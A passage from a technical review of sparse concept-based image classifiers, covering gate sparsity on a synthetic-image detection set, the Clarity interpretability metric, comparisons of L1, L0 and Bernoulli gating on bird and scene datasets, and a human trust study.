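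They then varied the sparsity weight $\beta$ on SynthCLIC, with $\alpha$ at 0.0001 and five training runs for each setting:

| $\beta$ | Mean average precision | Active concepts per image | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.84 | 72.6 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.88 | 13.7 | 13 |
| 0.0003 | 0.87 | 6.7 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 51 |

Reducing the number of active concepts from 73 to 14 improved detection, and about seven worked nearly as well, so a short explanation sacrifices almost no detection performance on this task. The share of active concepts also changes with $\beta$ as the theory predicts, unlike in the ablation on CUB.

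The last row is suspicious, though. With an average of 0.2 active concepts per image, most images have none, yet the model does as well as with 73. Willi and colleagues point out that the remaining weights grow as the gates close, so even a nearly closed gate may have a large effect, and the number of active concepts is only a rough guide to how complex an explanation is.

The gates themselves may also be separating real images from synthetic ones. Exactly a fifth of SynthCLIC's test images are real, so a single gate that opened for every real photograph and no synthetic ones would give an average of 0.2 and perfect detection, whatever concept it belonged to. The actual gates are less accurate than that, but each is a linear classifier on the image embedding, trained on the labels "real" and "synthetic", so they could work this way, in which case the concept names would explain very little.

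The selected concepts also change from one training run to the next. At $\beta = 0.0001$, precision varied by only about 0.01 between runs, but two runs shared on average only about 12 of their 30 most important concepts (a Jaccard index of 0.24). The linear classifier learned almost the same direction every time, with a similarity of 0.989 between runs, where 1 is identical, so the data do not explain the change in concepts.

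Overlapping concepts are a more likely cause. If "scan artifacts" and "print texture" have similar scores, a CDM can use either, and the random starting weights and masks may determine which. An elastic net's objective is convex, so a solver that runs to convergence finds essentially the same layer each time. A CDM has no such guarantee. In ten runs of the coarse-to-fine model on CUB, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points and the active share by one or two, but these totals don't show whether the same concepts were active.

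Willi and colleagues therefore interpret groups of related concepts instead of single ones. On CNNSpot, the strongest evidence for a synthetic image was visible flaws such as moiré patterns and tiling. On SynthCLIC, the leading concepts were often signs of a real photograph, such as scan artifacts and print texture, and each separated real from synthetic images less clearly.

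## The Clarity study: sparsity methods tested side by side

If gates can separate the classes by themselves, the concepts a CDM switches on for a photograph need not be visible in it. The Clarity study, first released in January 2026, used human labels to test whether a model that is both sparse and accurate selects the concepts that are actually in the image. It compared three ways of making a model sparse per image.

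### Three penalties on the same kind of gate

All three methods compute each concept's gate as a CDM does, from the number $u_j = a_j^\top e$, where $e$ is the image embedding and $a_j$ the concept's learned vector. They differ in how they train the gates:

| Method | Gate during training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\sigma(u_j)$, between 0 and 1 | Sum of the gates |
| L0 | Noisy sigmoid, stretched and clipped | Expected number of nonzero gates |
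| Bernoulli | Relaxed coin flip with probability $\sigma(u_j)$ | KL divergence from a prior of 0.0001 |

The Bernoulli method is essentially the same as the CDM's. The L0 method starts from the same relaxed coin flip, stretches its range from 0–1 to between −0.1 and 1.1, and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is set to exactly 0, and a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is set to 1. With the study's settings, the probability that a gate is not zero is $\sigma(u_j + 0.24)$. This is a smooth function of $u_j$, so gradient descent can directly lower the expected number of nonzero gates.

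The gates and the final layer train together on the class labels alone. The researchers then freeze the gates, choose a threshold, set each gate to 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and retrain the final layer. In all three methods a gate rises with $u_j$, so thresholding the gate is equivalent to thresholding $u_j$. The methods therefore produce the same kind of model, and any difference between them comes from training.

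### How to calculate Clarity

Clarity is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{precision}}}$$

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, and precision is the share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present. Measuring precision requires concept labels for every image, which few datasets have.

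Annotators marked 34 of CUB's 312 attributes for one photograph of a cactus wren. The table compares the study's clearest model with its most accurate one on this photograph. The accuracy row gives each model's accuracy on all the test images, because a single prediction can only be right or wrong.

| | Bernoulli gates, trained concept scores | L0 gates, CLIP concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Active concepts | 12 | 27 |
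| Of these, marked as present | 6 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Sparsity | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Clarity | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary average | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the three numbers, so the second model's good accuracy and sparsity don't hide its poor precision, as they would in an ordinary average.

Clarity does not penalize a model for missing concepts. The Bernoulli model left out 28 of the wren's 34 marked attributes without lowering its score. This is reasonable for an explanation, which only has to list the concepts used in the decision.

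A bigger weakness is that the sparsity term barely changes with the number of active concepts once most are off. Going from 49 active concepts to 11 on CUB raises sparsity only from 0.84 to 0.97. For one of the study's models, that change alone would raise Clarity from 0.56 to 0.57, though the explanation would be less than a quarter as long. The term would distinguish short explanations from long ones even less on ImageNet, where models use thousands of concepts. The CDM with 314 of 4,505 concepts active would have a sparsity of 0.93.

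### Results on birds and scenes

The researchers used the CUB and SUN datasets, with each dataset's own attributes as the concepts. SUN has 102 attributes. The concept scores came from two sources, CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, and a predictor trained on the human attribute labels.

The trained predictor scored concepts much more accurately than CLIP. On CUB, CLIP with ViT-L/14, the larger of its two backbones, gave a present attribute a higher score than an absent one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained predictor did so 86% of the time. On SUN, the figures were 73% for CLIP and 95% for the trained predictor.

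The next two tables give the result with the highest Clarity for each method. Each cell shows ViT-B/16 first and ViT-L/14 second. On CUB:

| Concept scores | Gates | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 58.65% / 68.75% | 2.0% / 2.6% | 18% / 18% | 0.363 / 0.367 |
| CLIP | L0 | 76.61% / 83.21% | 16.2% / 16.3% | 15% / 15% | 0.324 / 0.335 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 69.69% / 76.35% | 4.5% / 4.4% | 20% / 18% | 0.395 / 0.383 |
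| Predictor | L1 | 71.20% / 77.28% | 7.3% / 5.9% | 44% / 47% | 0.633 / 0.672 |
| Predictor | L0 | 73.50% / 79.95% | 17.9% / 15.7% | 33% / 34% | 0.536 / 0.557 |
| Predictor | Bernoulli | 69.64% / 77.48% | 3.8% / 3.4% | 53% / 54% | 0.686 / 0.717 |

And on SUN:

| Concept scores | Gates | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 55.37% / 60.18% | 19.0% / 20.7% | 15% / 15% | 0.313 / 0.316 |
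| CLIP | L0 | 60.46% / 65.13% | 43.4% / 44.3% | 10% / 10% | 0.225 / 0.231 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 56.45% / 62.03% | 27.4% / 28.2% | 13% / 13% | 0.281 / 0.282 |
| Predictor | L1 | 51.64% / 57.25% | 18.4% / 17.5% | 23% / 23% | 0.396 / 0.414 |
| Predictor | L0 | 54.95% / 59.73% | 21.2% / 19.9% | 26% / 27% | 0.431 / 0.452 |
| Predictor | Bernoulli | 52.23% / 56.40% | 13.7% / 12.6% | 33% / 35% | 0.489 / 0.515 |

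The published figures imply that annotators marked about 10% of the attributes for a CUB image and just under 7% for a SUN image, so picking attributes at random would give those precisions. On CUB, the gates on CLIP scores are less than twice as precise as random picking, even in the model that classifies 83% of the birds correctly.

The two Bernoulli models on CUB with ViT-B/16 match most closely in accuracy and sparsity. One classifies 69.69% of the images correctly with 4.5% of concepts active, and its Clarity is 0.395. The other classifies 69.64% correctly with 3.8% of concepts active, but its Clarity is 0.686. On SUN with ViT-L/14, the L1 gates on CLIP scores and the L0 gates on predictor scores both reach about 60% accuracy with about a fifth of the concepts active. Clarity is 0.316 for the L1 gates and 0.452 for the L0 gates.

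In both pairs the concept scores come from different sources, and in the first pair the penalty is the same. The choice of penalty matters less than the source of the scores. The researchers found that the three penalties gave similar accuracy at equal sparsity, with Bernoulli slightly more precise. L0 is the most accurate in every group of the tables, but it also has the most active concepts.

Better concept scores lead to better gates, even though the gates see only the image embedding and never the concept labels. A likely reason is that a good predictor gives an absent attribute a score near zero, so opening its gate adds almost nothing to the class scores but still incurs the penalty. CLIP's similarities are usually well above zero even for absent attributes, so opening a gate affects the class scores whether or not the attribute is present, and the gate can signal the class regardless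 of what its concept means. The study does not test this explanation.

The share of correct yes-or-no attribute labels hides these differences because it favours masks that switch off nearly every concept. On CUB, the Bernoulli gates get 87% with CLIP scores and 90% with the predictor, but selecting no concepts would also give about 90%.

### Learned gates against a plain cutoff

A later version of the study adds simpler ways to select concepts, which show more directly what the learned gates gain and lose. One keeps every concept whose predicted probability is above a cutoff. Another keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring concepts. All models below use CUB and ViT-L/14.

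| Selection | Active concepts | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, above 0.0001 | 95.6% | 81.09% | 11% | 0.089 |
| Predictor, above 0.5 | 6.4% | 61.69% | 65% | 0.711 |
| Predictor, above 0.7 | 3.3% | 46.87% | 77% | 0.671 |
| Predictor, 32 highest | 10.3% | 60.72% | 55% | 0.654 |
| Predictor, Bernoulli gates | 3.4% | 77.48% | 54% | 0.717 |
| CLIP, 64 highest | 20.5% | 50.62% | 14% | 0.290 |
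| CLIP, L0 gates | 16.3% | 83.21% | 15% | 0.335 |

With about ten active concepts per image, the Bernoulli gates are 31 points more accurate than the cutoff of 0.7 but 23 points less precise. The researchers call this the flexibility-interpretability trade-off. A model that can select concepts freely gains accuracy partly by selecting ones that are not in the image.

The first row is close to a dense model, so comparing the other rows with it also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to per-image sparsity. Accuracy is 3.6 points below that row with Bernoulli gates and 1.1 points below it with L0 gates on the same predictor, which leave about 49 concepts active. The gates can add class information of their own, so a selection that followed the image faithfully would probably lose more accuracy.

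The Clarity values for the simple selections in this table are recalculated. The published values for the cutoffs leave out sparsity, which the researchers suggest as an option for models that don't aim to be sparse, while those for selecting the highest scores fit neither version of the formula. As published, the value for the cutoff of 0.5 is 0.63, well below the 0.717 of the Bernoulli gates. With the same formula for both, the values are much closer, at 0.711 and 0.717 with sparsity and 0.634 and 0.635 without it.

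The best learned gates and an ordinary concept model with a cutoff of 0.5 therefore have practically equal Clarity scores, although one is 16 points more accurate and the other is 12 points more precise. The more accurate model would suit someone who needs a bird identified, and the more precise one would be better for a reliable description of the bird.

### Models with sparse weights

The later version also measures the label-free model, the post-hoc model and Sparse-CBM, all with CUB's attributes as concepts. These models have no gates, so the researchers count a concept as active if its contribution to the predicted class exceeds a threshold in absolute value. At the thresholds with the highest Clarity, the results were:

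| Model | Active concepts | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 6.1% | 73.48% | 16% | 0.346 |
| Post-hoc | 19.2% | 56.42% | 11% | 0.243 |
| Sparse-CBM | 7.1% | 24.90% | 10% | 0.200 |

The post-hoc model and Sparse-CBM were no more precise than random selection. Adjusting the strength and mix of the elastic net changed the post-hoc model's sparsity and accuracy, but its precision stayed at 10 to 11%. The label-free model did not always converge in the default 1,000 training steps, so the researchers also tried 5,000.

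Counting contributions this way is partly unfair to the label-free model, because many of its contributions are "NOT" concepts. "NOT a red head" can be correct, but Clarity counts it as an error because the annotators did not mark a red head. Counting only concepts with positive scores would give a better comparison with gates.

### How much depends on the labels, tuning and backbone

Precision counts every unmarked attribute as absent, but CUB's labels are known to have gaps. If two of the wren's six "wrong" concepts were actually visible, precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and Clarity from 0.69 to 0.78. These gaps lower every model's scores, but probably not equally. The trained predictor learned from the same kind of labels used to evaluate it, so unlike CLIP, it can pick up the annotators' habits, including what they tend to leave out. Some SUN attributes, such as "stressful", cannot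 even be seen directly. Missing labels could therefore explain part of the difference between CLIP and the predictor, but they could hardly explain a precision of 18% against 54%.

The ranking of the penalties is less certain. The researchers tried five learning rates, several penalty strengths and 17 thresholds, and describe the results as indicative. For each method, they report the setting with the highest Clarity. They describe no separate validation set, so they may have chosen these settings on the test images. Five runs of the Bernoulli gates with CLIP scores on CUB gave a standard deviation of about 0.01 in Clarity. In that setting, Bernoulli leads L1 by 0.03 with one backbone and 0.02 with the other, and better tuning of L1 might remove this lead.

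Changing the backbone from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raises accuracy by 4 to 10 points but doesn't change the order of the penalties in any of the four groups. Both backbones are versions of CLIP, so we don't know whether the order would hold for a network trained on birds or on ImageNet. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of systematic comparisons between backbones as a general problem for concept models.

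### Does Clarity predict what people trust?

The later version of the study tests the measure on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They saw the most active concepts for a CUB image, up to 70, coloured by whether each supported or opposed the prediction. They used these to judge whether the model was right, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Each person judged 30 explanations from a pool of 800, which covered 100 images.

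Models with the trained predictor averaged 0.79, and those that used CLIP scores averaged −0.03. Across models, average trust and Clarity correlated at about 0.97, whether or not Clarity included sparsity.

That correlation comes from only eight models, since there were 800 explanations of 100 images. The models fall into two groups, one high in both trust and Clarity and one low in both. Two such groups produce a high correlation even if Clarity cannot rank the models within either group. The experiment supports the finding that people trust concepts from a trained predictor more than concepts from CLIP, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice the difference between L1 and Bernoulli gates.
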